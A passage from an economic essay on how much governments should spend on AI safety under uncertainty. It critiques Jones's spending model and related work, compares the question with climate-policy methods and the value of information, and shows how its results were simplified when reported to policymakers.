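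p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With every step at 50%, this comes to 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps, so they don't predict the risk. For a grid of growth rates, discount rates and levels of risk aversion, they calculate what a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept or pay. Each entry in the grid is like a central run because its inputs have no probabilities attached.

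The preferred case assumes risk aversion of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI that raises growth to 30% a year. The planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With risk aversion of 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

Most of that gap comes from how they scale consumption. They define it as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their results match a current level of about 47,000 times that minimum, which would make sense if people could live on $1 a year. With risk aversion of 2, people today would then already have 99.998% of the greatest possible welfare, so growth could add almost nothing. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $20 million, compared with 6 years of consumption in Jones's paper. The last column of the table recalculates their limits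 with survival costing $1,000 a year.

| Risk aversion | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, death rate also halves | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | Same, survival at $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – | – |

The findings on willingness to pay are more robust because they use log utility, which is less sensitive to the scale. Suppose there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if that doesn't happen, a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. At the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 25% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. With survival at $1,000 a year, the figure is still 18%. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5%, or 75% on the revised scale.

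These sacrifices are smaller than they sound. When consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up a quarter of it forever leaves people about one year behind where they would have been. The sacrifices also begin only when AI takes over, when the economy is growing much faster than today's. And they are made in exchange for complete safety, whereas a real programme might reduce the risk very little. Growiec and Prettner conclude that current underinvestment in safety is "colossal", but that conclusion also needs an estimate of how effective safety spending is, which their model doesn't contain.

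Risk aversion has a large effect in both papers but hardly matters in the spending model. Lowering it from 2 to 1 raises the published central run from 15.8% to only about 18% of GDP, because the model fixes the value of life separately and risk aversion affects only the cost of the spending. An analyst who varied it in that model alone could easily conclude that it was unimportant.

### What the asteroid comparison shows

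Chevalier tested the spending model against what governments do. Her estimate that the United States spent about $0.75 million per expected life saved on asteroid defence depends on how she counts the deaths. About 40% of the risk in her calculation comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and she treats a hit anywhere in the country as if it killed the whole population. Without those asteroids, the figure is about $1.2 million. She also counts only ten years of benefits, although she thinks the programme may have halved the risk permanently. Counting more years would lower the figure.

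A low cost per life saved also doesn't prove that the government places a low value on lives. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 might have been willing to pay $500. Chevalier infers the value from the cost by assuming that further spending would have kept saving lives at the same cost. If it would have saved far fewer lives per dollar, the government might have spent the right amount while valuing lives at the usual rate. She acknowledges this and still thinks spending was probably too low.

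The comparison is better evidence about politics. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA, yet the programme remained small. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing. Jones's model leaves out other countries. They could rely on AI safety research paid for by the United States without contributing, and might take more risks to get ahead if the United States restricted its own AI companies. Either response would make American spending less effective than the model assumes.

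### Slowing AI, biased surveys and ambiguity

Lashkari points out that neither of Jones's papers lets people choose both how intensively to use AI and how much to spend on safety. The earlier paper includes only the first choice, and the later one only the second. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. In the earlier model, at today's consumption, another year of 10% growth is worth having only if its extinction risk is below about 1.7%. Above that, stopping would be better than continuing without any safety spending. Including both choices could lower the best safety budget, because a slowdown might remove risks that money would otherwise have to address, or raise it, because a slowdown might give researchers time to use the money well.

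He also doubts the survey behind many estimates of the baseline risk. Overconfidence and the framing of the questions may have biased the answers, and he quotes critics who say the survey reflects the outlook of people already worried about extinction. If such biases doubled the answers, correcting for them would lower the survey's median from 5% to 2.5%, almost exactly the break-even risk in the corrected model. But researchers whose careers depend on AI also have a motive to play down the danger, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

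Lashkari also suggests using the maxmin rule to allow for ambiguity aversion, which gives the limits of the range even more influence. With the other inputs at their central values, recommended spending in the corrected model is zero if the highest plausible risk is 2%, and 15.8% of GDP if it is 10%. Ambiguity aversion does not always favor more spending, however. If the rule is applied to effectiveness instead, recommended spending is always zero, because Jones's range includes the possibility that spending achieves nothing.

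### The chance that the model is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined a more basic problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability of a catastrophe is

P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

When the reported risk is tiny, the second term can be much larger than the first. The physicists' upper limit for the Brookhaven collider was 2 in 100 million. If their argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth in that case, the second term would be 10 in 100 million. Expert calculations sometimes fail. Physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would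 hardly react.

For AI, the argument matters most for extreme estimates. Suppose someone's model gives a risk of 0.01%, but they admit a 5% chance that the model is wrong and would put the risk at 5% if it were. Their overall estimate should be about 0.26%, or 26 times the model's figure. Someone who starts at 99% and admits a 10% chance of error should come down to about 90%. An estimate of 1% changes less, because plausible errors are smaller relative to it.

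The same reasoning applies to a recommended budget of zero. In the corrected model with a baseline risk of 0 to 2%, the first dollar returns 49 cents on average. In a rival model with a 10% risk, it would return about $4.20. If the rival model has more than about a 14% chance of being right, some spending is worthwhile. The argument's weakness is that nobody has evidence for what the risk would be if the corrected model is flawed, so a critic can choose a figure that gives almost any answer.

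### Proposals for explicit risk models

Analysts can reduce such errors by setting out the steps to a catastrophe so that others can check them. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and compare two versions for AI. In the first, analysts describe scenarios in detail and estimate how likely and harmful each one is. In the second, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that influence it.

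A Bayesian network can represent the correlation that independent sampling misses. One variable for how hard AI is to control could affect both the baseline risk and the effectiveness of research, and analysts could update it as they learned from tests and incidents. But a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated ones.

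They also describe a framework that sorts AI risks into broad bands and records the assumptions behind each rating. Bands may help a regulator decide which dangers to examine first, but they are too coarse for setting a budget. A programme that lowers the risk from 5% to 4.9% could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars without moving the risk into a lower band.

None of these methods covers a disaster that nobody has imagined. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates their probabilities and costs. The teams would repeat this regularly so that more disasters are imagined before they happen. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive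 caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

The scenarios would be most useful for budgets if they included what could have stopped each disaster and how much it would have cost, because that would provide evidence of effectiveness. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to cover ways of reducing the harm. But insurers estimate terrorism losses from known buildings and policies, and they lose money if their estimates are wrong. No insurer would be left to pay claims after human extinction, so the method suits smaller AI disasters better than extinction, which dominates these models.

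## Whether uncertainty favours spending now or waiting to learn

A government has to decide how much to spend before detailed risk models and insurance exercises are finished. It could spend heavily now and cut back if the danger turns out to be small, or it could hold its money until the evidence improves. The budgets calculated so far don't show which is better, because they were calculated assuming the government sets its budget once for the whole period.

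### Why averaged runs cannot settle timing

An average of the best policies from many Monte Carlo runs does not account for learning, because the decision maker in each run already knows the true inputs and so has no reason to wait or hedge. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that such an average assumes that nobody knows the true inputs today but everybody will know them before setting a policy. Jones's average of optima makes the same assumption.

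The optimum under uncertainty avoids this mistake, but it commits the government to one plan whatever it later finds out. Lemoine and Rudik recommend solving for a rule that gives the best policy in every situation that might arise. Write V_t(S, I) for the highest expected welfare from time t onwards, when S describes the state of the world and I the evidence so far. Then

V_t(S, I) = max over x of { u(x, S) + β E[V_{t+1}(S′, I′)] }

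Here x is today's policy, u is today's welfare, β discounts the future, and S′ and I′ are next period's state and evidence. Today's policy can change both S′ and I′, so the equation accounts for both a policy's results and the evidence it produces. Solving it takes a lot of computation because the analyst needs the value of every combination of state and evidence that might come next.

### Climate policy with learning

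In *Optimal climate policy*, the climate economists Crost and Traeger (2013) compared the two methods by rebuilding Nordhaus's DICE model so that the decision maker faces uncertainty in every period. They focused on uncertainty about the damage from warming and found that averaging separate runs gives the wrong size for uncertainty's effect and can even give the wrong sign. The averages could also be contradictory, with the recommended share of emissions to cut and the recommended spending on cutting them moving in opposite directions.

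In an earlier working paper, *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Crost and Traeger (2010) describe a case in which averaging produces a path that no single world could follow. The averaged path has a higher temperature but less damage than a path that could really happen.

They also found that the effect of uncertainty depends on where it enters the model. When the planet has warmed by T degrees, DICE divides output by 1 + bT^k, with k equal to 2. At 3°C, the damage term bT^k is about 2.6%. If k could be 1.65 or 2.35, the term would be 1.7% or 3.75%, which average slightly more than 2.6%, so uncertainty about k raises the best carbon tax. Uncertainty about b lowers it, because each further rise in b reduces output by slightly less than the one before. For uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide,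 the averaged runs came "surprisingly close" to the proper answer. But an analyst can't know whether this shortcut has failed without doing the full calculation.

Two studies used the full method to test whether learning about climate sensitivity justifies a lower carbon tax today. The table gives the taxes they estimated, in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Study and year of the tax | Sensitivity known | Uncertain, little or no learning | Uncertain, with learning |
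|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Rudik, 2005 | $7.80 | $7.87 | $8.52 |
| Jensen and Traeger, 2014 | $10.90 | $13.50 | $13.20 |

Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, model a decision maker who starts with a bell curve for climate sensitivity centred on 3°C and updates it each year from the observed temperature. Uncertainty raises the best emissions tax today by about 25%, and the speed of learning hardly changes that. The higher tax cuts emissions by only about 2%, because it raises the share of emissions avoided from 16% to about 18%. A strong aversion to ambiguity makes almost no difference.

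Lemoine and Rudik find a much smaller effect, most of which comes from the expectation of learning. They split it into channels:

- **Precaution.** Each extra degree does more harm than the last, so a wider spread of possible temperatures raises the expected harm from emissions.
- **Insurance.** Extra emissions may warm the planet most in the worlds where warming is most costly.
- **Adapting to news.** Bad news about the climate is harder to cope with on a planet that is already hot.
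- **Active learning.** Higher emissions make the climate's response easier to measure, which is an argument for a lower tax. They also make future beliefs more volatile, which is costly if bad news hurts more than good news helps.

In Lemoine and Rudik's model, the drawback of volatile beliefs slightly outweighs the benefit of faster measurement, so even the chance to learn from emissions doesn't justify emitting more. The largest channel is an adjustment for uncertainty further in the future, since warming takes decades to appear. They also describe a study by Kelly and Tan in which learning greatly weakens the effect of uncertainty, but they can't say which modelling choices explain the difference.

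These results count against a general rule that uncertainty is a reason to wait, but they don't transfer directly to AI. Governments can adjust a carbon tax every year as new climate data come in, whereas an AI catastrophe could end learning altogether.

### Money that may prove unneeded and a world that may prove fragile

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. For example, a company can build a factory now or wait to see whether demand holds up. It can't recover the money once it builds, so waiting may be better even if the factory has a small expected profit. A government that delays AI safety spending likewise keeps money it may turn out not to need to spend. But extinction is even less reversible than spending, so acting early also has option value, because it helps protect the world in case the risk turns out to be high. Theory alone doesn't determine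 which option value is larger.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous and is otherwise harmless. If it is dangerous, it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which a safety programme would lower by three percentage points. That reduction is worth 3.6 years of consumption per person if survival is worth 120. The programme costs half a year of consumption per person, which nobody can recover once the government has committed it. At some point, conclusive evidence will show whether AI is dangerous.

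Write p for the chance that AI is dangerous, B for the benefit of the programme if it is, C for the cost, and q for the share of the danger that comes before the evidence does. The expected gains, ignoring discounting and the small chance that nobody survives to pay, are

act now: pB − C

wait: p[(1 − q)B − C]

Acting now is better when

pqB > (1 − p)C

The left side is the protection lost by waiting, and the right side is the money saved by waiting if AI is harmless. With these numbers, the government should act now if more than 56% of the danger comes before the evidence arrives.

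The government could also start with a fifth of the spending, assuming that buys a third of the protection, and pay for the rest if AI turns out to be dangerous. The table gives the expected gain from each plan, in years of consumption per person.

| Share of the danger before the evidence | Full programme now | Wait, then decide | Start small, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
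| 50% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The small start is best when between a third and two thirds of the danger comes first. It is nearly as good as waiting when a quarter comes first, so it is a sensible choice for a government that doesn't know q.

Two changes to the example favour acting early. Safety research takes time, so a late programme may achieve less. If it provides only half the protection against the remaining danger, the government should act now once more than 11% of the danger comes before the evidence arrives, instead of 56%. Safety budgets are also easier to stop than factories. If the government can cancel half of the spending when the evidence arrives, the threshold falls from 56% to 28%.

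The 2026 expert panel's median forecasts for rapid AI progress give a rough idea of q. About a tenth of this century's danger would come before 2030, and half before 2050. Waiting for evidence that arrives in 2030 looks attractive if late research works as well as early research, but waiting until 2050 looks much less so.

Waiting may also produce no evidence. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy AI, pilot it or wait. If the company waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, which it could learn from a pilot at limited cost. Similarly, a government can learn about the danger by watching AI develop, but someone has to fund safety research before anyone can find out whether it works.

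### Delaying AI itself

So far, waiting has meant delaying safety spending while AI development continues. Much of the economic work on AI instead studies delaying AI itself.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. There is initially a 20% chance that the technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers this chance, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

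A sector should switch once its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. At the start, the chance of being trapped is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5% a year. In the main examples, the best plan starts slowly and then speeds up. Every sector has switched after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, or after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the harm grows with its capabilities. For a sector in which the damage would be twice the technology's output, the loss from being trapped equals about 120 years of today's output at the lower growth rate and 550 at the higher one. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important compared with the distant future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

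Waiting sacrifices little in the model because the new technology keeps improving even if nobody uses it. After ten years of waiting at the higher growth rate, society gives up about 20% of extra output a year and can then adopt the improved version at once. In reality, AI companies fund much of their research with money from customers and investors, so a long delay in adoption would probably slow the technology's improvement.

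The case for gradual adoption also applies poorly to extinction. In the model, adoption affects how much damage a disaster does but not whether it happens, so using AI in only a few sectors limits the harm. Extinction would be just as bad if it began in one sector as in all of them. Slow adoption would help only if it made extinction less likely or gave researchers time to make it less likely.

### When learning requires use

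*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) disputes the assumption that evidence of harm arrives with time alone. In its two-period model, regulators discover harm only by seeing AI in use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Waiting then gives up both the benefits of AI and the evidence of its harms.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, its harm would be 4 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, AI is worth adopting if the chance of harm is below 25%. If people can stop using AI after discovering harm, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%. At 35%, the first period loses 0.4 on average, but the second gains 0.585 because people continue only if AI has proved safe. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft would put the limit at 61%,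 but it has a sign error.)

If people can't stop using AI once they adopt it, the effect of being able to learn more about its harms depends on how worried they are at the start. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt AI fully if they couldn't learn more, but should adopt it in only about 69% of possible uses if they can. Someone who puts the chance at 28% would avoid AI altogether if they couldn't learn more, but should otherwise try it in about 42% of uses to find out more.

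Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. His argument is a good reason not to delay everything until laboratory tests are complete for those harms. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that nobody survives, because people would discover the harm too late to respond. Smaller accidents could still give useful warnings, but only if they resemble the large one closely enough.

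Gan studies a shorter delay, in which a company uses the extra time to produce protection. The scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI would surpass top human experts 18 months later, with a 75% chance of catastrophe before then. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk near 1% without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

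Gan proposes putting all computing power into safety research first and then following the original development schedule. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can match the original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Most of the rest can go to more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for both promises to hold, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years.

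Safety research might be more productive later, when better models can help with it. But until then, existing models are dangerous and have less protection, and a late pause can't undo a catastrophe. Gan's other study found that a regulator loses almost nothing by committing early unless safety work also speeds up capability.

### What better evidence is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with a piece of evidence, minus the expected gain from deciding without it. Lemoine and Rudik note that averaged runs are useful here, because the average welfare across the runs, unlike the average policy, shows how well a decision maker would do if the truth were about to become known.

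In the two-period example, a government that will never learn whether AI is dangerous should start the full programme, for an expected gain of 0.22 years. If it could find out at once, it would spend only in the 20% of cases where AI is dangerous, and its expected gain would be 0.62 years. The information is therefore worth 0.40 years, or 80% of the cost of the programme.

To include effectiveness, suppose the programme has an even chance of removing six percentage points of risk or none, instead of certainly removing three.

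| What the government learns before deciding | Expected gain | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | – |
| Whether AI is dangerous | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| The same, from a study that is right 80% of the time | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| The same, from a study that is right 60% of the time | 0.22 | 0 |
| Whether the programme works | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Both for certain | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The weaker study is worthless because it can't change the decision. Even if it finds that AI is harmless, the chance of danger falls only from 20% to 14%, and the programme is still just worth its cost. Learning both facts is worth less than the combined value of learning each alone, because either one can be enough to cancel a wasteful programme.

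Evidence also loses value as the danger passes. If the government can start small, evidence about whether AI is dangerous is worth 0.40 years if it arrives immediately, 0.22 years if it arrives after a quarter of the danger has passed, and 0.08 years after half. After two thirds it is worth nothing, because the government should already have committed to the full programme.

In the corrected Jones model, learning how effective spending is has more value than learning the baseline risk. These estimates are for a programme small enough that every dollar returns as much as the first, with one input varied at a time and the others held at their central values. If the baseline risk is between 0 and 2%, learning its exact value is worth nothing, because even at 2% the first dollar returns only 85 cents. Learning the effectiveness of spending is worth about 10 cents per dollar of the programme,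 because there is a 19% chance that it is high enough to justify spending. If the baseline risk is between 0 and 10%, learning the risk is worth about 12 cents per dollar and learning the effectiveness about 15 cents.

Those amounts are upper limits, because they assume perfect and immediate evidence. A randomised comparison of funded and unfunded research groups would measure only part of the effect of spending, and its results would take time. But 10 cents per dollar of a $10 billion programme is $1 billion, which would pay for a large trial. In Gan's scenario, evidence on the productivity of safety research would also reduce customers' losses from the delay. A regulator who could rely on the scenario's central estimate would need only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers would lose 4.1% of the value of five years of services instead of 13%.

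## How to report the result to policymakers

Officials who must choose between spending now and waiting for better evidence rarely read a model's full results. They usually get someone else's summary of a sentence or two. Most short accounts of Jones's model did not mention that the best budget was zero in a third of his runs.

### How the Jones result travelled

In the abstract of his January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that "it is optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considered. By March, he had softened this to say that such spending "can be justified". Both versions describe how often the best budget is 1% of GDP or more. Neither sets a minimum, because the best budget is zero in 33.1% of the draws.

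That 33.1% appears only in the results section of the March paper. The introduction and conclusion give only the mean of about 8%, so someone who reads just those sections can't report the 33.1%. The conclusion also attaches the mean to the wrong inputs. It gives the best budget as "more than 8%" for a case in which spending can remove up to half the risk and spending a year of GDP would remove half of that. Those inputs belong to the central run, whose best budget is 15.8%.

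Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister, may have followed that wording. In a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury), he gave "above 8 per cent" as the result of Jones's baseline calibration. He also said 1% was worth spending "in some calibrations", which is weaker than Jones's "most". He did not mention the zeros when he gave these figures.

Newspaper readers got a stronger claim. The New York Times published *How Much Should We Spend to Avoid the A.I. Apocalypse?* in November 2025, and DT Next's reprint, *Future-proofing*, says that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in "almost every scenario". That is true of the dozen or so cases Jones picked by hand, where the best budget is always above 5%, but not of the random draws. The column explains that spending would be a bad idea if the risk were low or mitigation were hopeless, but it doesn't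 say how often that happened.

The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) turned Jones's two headline numbers into a range, giving the conclusion as "between 1-8% of GDP annually", or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion. (If 1% is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion.) But 1% is a threshold and 8% is a mean, so they are not the ends of a range. Judging by the published percentiles, only about a fifth of the draws fall between them. A third are at zero, and more than two-fifths are above 8%.

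The post also found that these sums were 3,000 to 15,000 times global safety spending in 2024 (about $100 million). Such comparisons go out of date quickly, since philanthropists alone expected to give many times that $100 million in 2026.

Economists also simplified the result. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper, cites Jones in passing as finding that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile, without the qualifier "most scenarios". Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, reported from a conference that Jones had shown people should be willing to pay $100 billion to reduce the risk "significantly". At the model's central values, spending $100 billion a year for ten years removes about 2% of the mitigable risk, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.99%.

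Gilson's article for Stanford's business school is the best of the public accounts because it reports, directly after the 8%, that optimal spending is zero in one-third of runs. However, it presents the 1% as a minimum, saying optimal spending "should be at least 1%". It also attributes the zeros to cases where the risk is negligible or the efforts are ineffective. The published model also gives zero when the risk is 0.5%, half of that risk is mitigable, and spending a year of GDP would remove a fifth of the mitigable half, because the first dollar then returns only 68 cents.

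| Account | Figures given | Runs at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, paper, March 2025 | Mean of 8.1%; at least 1% in 65.1% of runs | 33.1% |
| Jones, slides, August 2025 | The same, then $100 billion a year | 33.1% |
| Jones, abstract of the published chapter | At least 1% in most scenarios | Dropped |
| Impatient_Longtermist, October 2025 | 1% to 8% | Dropped |
| DT Next, reprint of the November 2025 column | At least 1% in almost every scenario; average of 8% | Mentioned, without the share |
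| *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, November 2025 | At least 1% | Dropped |
| Gans, undated | $100 billion; 5% of GDP | Dropped |
| Gilson, January 2026 | At least 1%; slightly more than 8% | About one-third |
| Jones, slides, February 2026 | 5% rule of thumb; $100 billion | Dropped |
| Australian Treasury, May 2026 | 1% in some calibrations; above 8% | Dropped |

A briefing that relies on Jones should also mention his employer. According to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of his latest essay, he would work for the AI company Anthropic from 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. Anthropic contacted him after he had finished the essay and more than a year after he first circulated the spending results.

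### How US agencies reported the cost of carbon

US agencies had a similar problem with the social cost of carbon, which they reported in a fixed format for more than a decade. An interagency group ran three climate-economy models on five scenarios for growth and emissions, with 10,000 random draws for each combination. This gave 150,000 estimates at each discount rate, and the group summarized the full set in four numbers. Its 2021 update reported mean damage of $14, $51 and $76 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, at discount rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5% respectively. The fourth number, $152, was the 95th percentile at the 3% rate and represented the chance that damage would be much worse than expected.

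The group averaged over uncertain science but gave each discount rate its own column, because the choice of rate is partly ethical and more data would not settle it. It reported a high percentile but no low one, and the National Academies of Sciences recommended in a 2016 review that it show both.

In December 2023 EPA published new means of $120, $190 and $340, at near-term discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%. The headline table no longer included a 95th percentile, because EPA had built risk aversion into the estimates.

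President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. In May 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal rules, told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly requires one. Robinson's objection to EPA's treatment of air pollution applies here too, since the totals now leave out the benefit of cutting these emissions.

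The older format is still a useful model for AI, with one adjustment. The carbon figures average the damage from one more tonne, and a regulator compares that average with the cost of avoiding the tonne. Jones instead averages the recommended budgets. The nearest AI equivalent of a carbon cost is the average return on the first dollar of safety spending. In the corrected model this is 49 cents if the baseline risk is between 0 and 2%, and about $2.45 if it is between 0 and 10%. An official can compare either figure with the dollar spent. The upper limit on the risk should have its own columns, as the discount rate does for carbon, because a single average would hide the assumption that determines whether the return exceeds a dollar.

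*Circular A-4* (2003), OMB's general instructions for regulatory analysis, also calls for more than one number. Agencies should give a central estimate, such as the mean or median, along with other useful information such as ranges and high and low percentiles. They must analyse uncertainty quantitatively for any rule with effects above $1 billion a year. OMB considers worst-case analysis usually inadequate because it can't be used to calculate expected net benefits. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 text in 2025. The instructions would normally apply to a costly federal rule on AI, but Congress could vote for a safety budget without any such analysis.

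### The reasonable worst case in Britain

The British government bases its planning on the kind of scenario that OMB advises against. Its *National Risk Register* gives each acute risk a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version of the event after analysts exclude highly unlikely variations. Analysts then score each scenario separately for likelihood and impact, from one to five.

This works well for emergency planners, who need to know how many hospital beds or generators to prepare. But the result depends heavily on what the analysts exclude. In the 2017 register, the scenario for a new infectious disease had up to 100 deaths, far fewer than the scenario for pandemic influenza. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

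The format is poorly suited to an AI catastrophe. Extinction is the sort of variation analysts would set aside first, although it accounts for nearly all of the expected loss in models like Jones's. The top impact score starts at about 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would score the same as one that killed everyone.

The register has never scored such a scenario, so a minister who wanted a figure for the baseline risk would have to look elsewhere. The 2023 edition put AI among the "chronic" risks, meaning long-term problems that wear down security or the economy. Its short passage on AI gave disinformation and lost competitiveness as examples of harm, but no likelihood or impact scores. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis.

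### Experiments on stating uncertainty

Officials may hesitate to publish a range because they expect it to reduce public trust in them. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

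Those were official statistics with fairly narrow ranges. A recommended budget could be zero or 40% of GDP, and admitting that the evidence behind it is poor may reduce trust more. Claudia Schneider and colleagues examined the effect of such admissions in *The Effects of Quality of Evidence Communication on Perception of Public Health Information About COVID-19* (2021). They told people that eye protection could reduce infections and varied a label on the quality of the evidence. People who read that the quality was low trusted the information less than those who read that it was high, and were less inclined to act on it. This is sensible, and an honest label on an AI estimate should also lower confidence in the number. A government that omits the label to protect trust is seeking more trust than the evidence justifies.

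Words are a poor substitute for numbers when reporting probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. Their estimates were too close to 50% for both high- and low-probability phrases, and varied with their views on climate change. Letting them consult the IPCC's definitions did little to help.

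Budescu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014) and found the same pattern. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase in the sentence.

With AI, this mistake would raise safety budgets. Suppose a briefing calls a 1% risk "very unlikely" and a minister takes that to mean 15%. In the corrected model, the first dollar of safety spending returns 42 cents if the risk is 1% and about $6.30 if it is 15%.

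In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Their results do not help with the choice between reporting a mean or a median, because they varied the subject of the headlines and not the way the headlines expressed uncertainty.

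In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, examples of rare events greatly lowered people's estimates of AI risk. A briefing can likewise put a small probability next to others of known size, such as an American's roughly 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident over ten years.

### Incredible certitude and the fear of ranges

Manski's *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) criticises analysts who make exact predictions that their evidence can't support. In one of its main examples, the Congressional Budget Office told Congress in March 2010 that the health care bill would cut deficits by $138 billion over the decade to 2019. The office gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would react. Both parties had agreed to treat the office's numbers as the official score, even though few people believed the forecast was that precise.

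Manski calls another pattern "dueling certitudes", in which rival analysts start from different assumptions and each reach an exact answer. Forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% and at zero are an example. He is concerned about the decisions that follow, because an official who sees only one number can't tell that minimax regret would favour a different budget, or that a study of effectiveness might be worth paying for.

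In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc found experimental support for giving people the odds. Participants decided whether to pay for salting roads on a series of winter nights. Those who saw the probability of freezing as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions and kept more of their trust when forecasts turned out wrong. But a government deciding on AI safety can't practice as road crews do, by making the same choice many times and seeing the results.

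Many officials dislike ranges. Manski repeats a story that President Lyndon Johnson, when an economist offered him a range, replied that ranges are for cattle. A more serious concern is that a wide range becomes an excuse to do nothing. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a related experiment. Groups of ten people paid into a common fund, and everyone lost money in a simulated catastrophe if the fund fell short of a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew it was €150, but groups almost always failed when it could be anywhere from €100 to €200. Uncertainty about how much the catastrophe would cost them made little difference.

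The groups failed because players stopped trusting one another to pay, so the result applies better to several countries sharing the cost of AI safety than to one government setting its own budget. The EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its clean-air rules is a more direct example, because the agency cited uncertainty as its reason.

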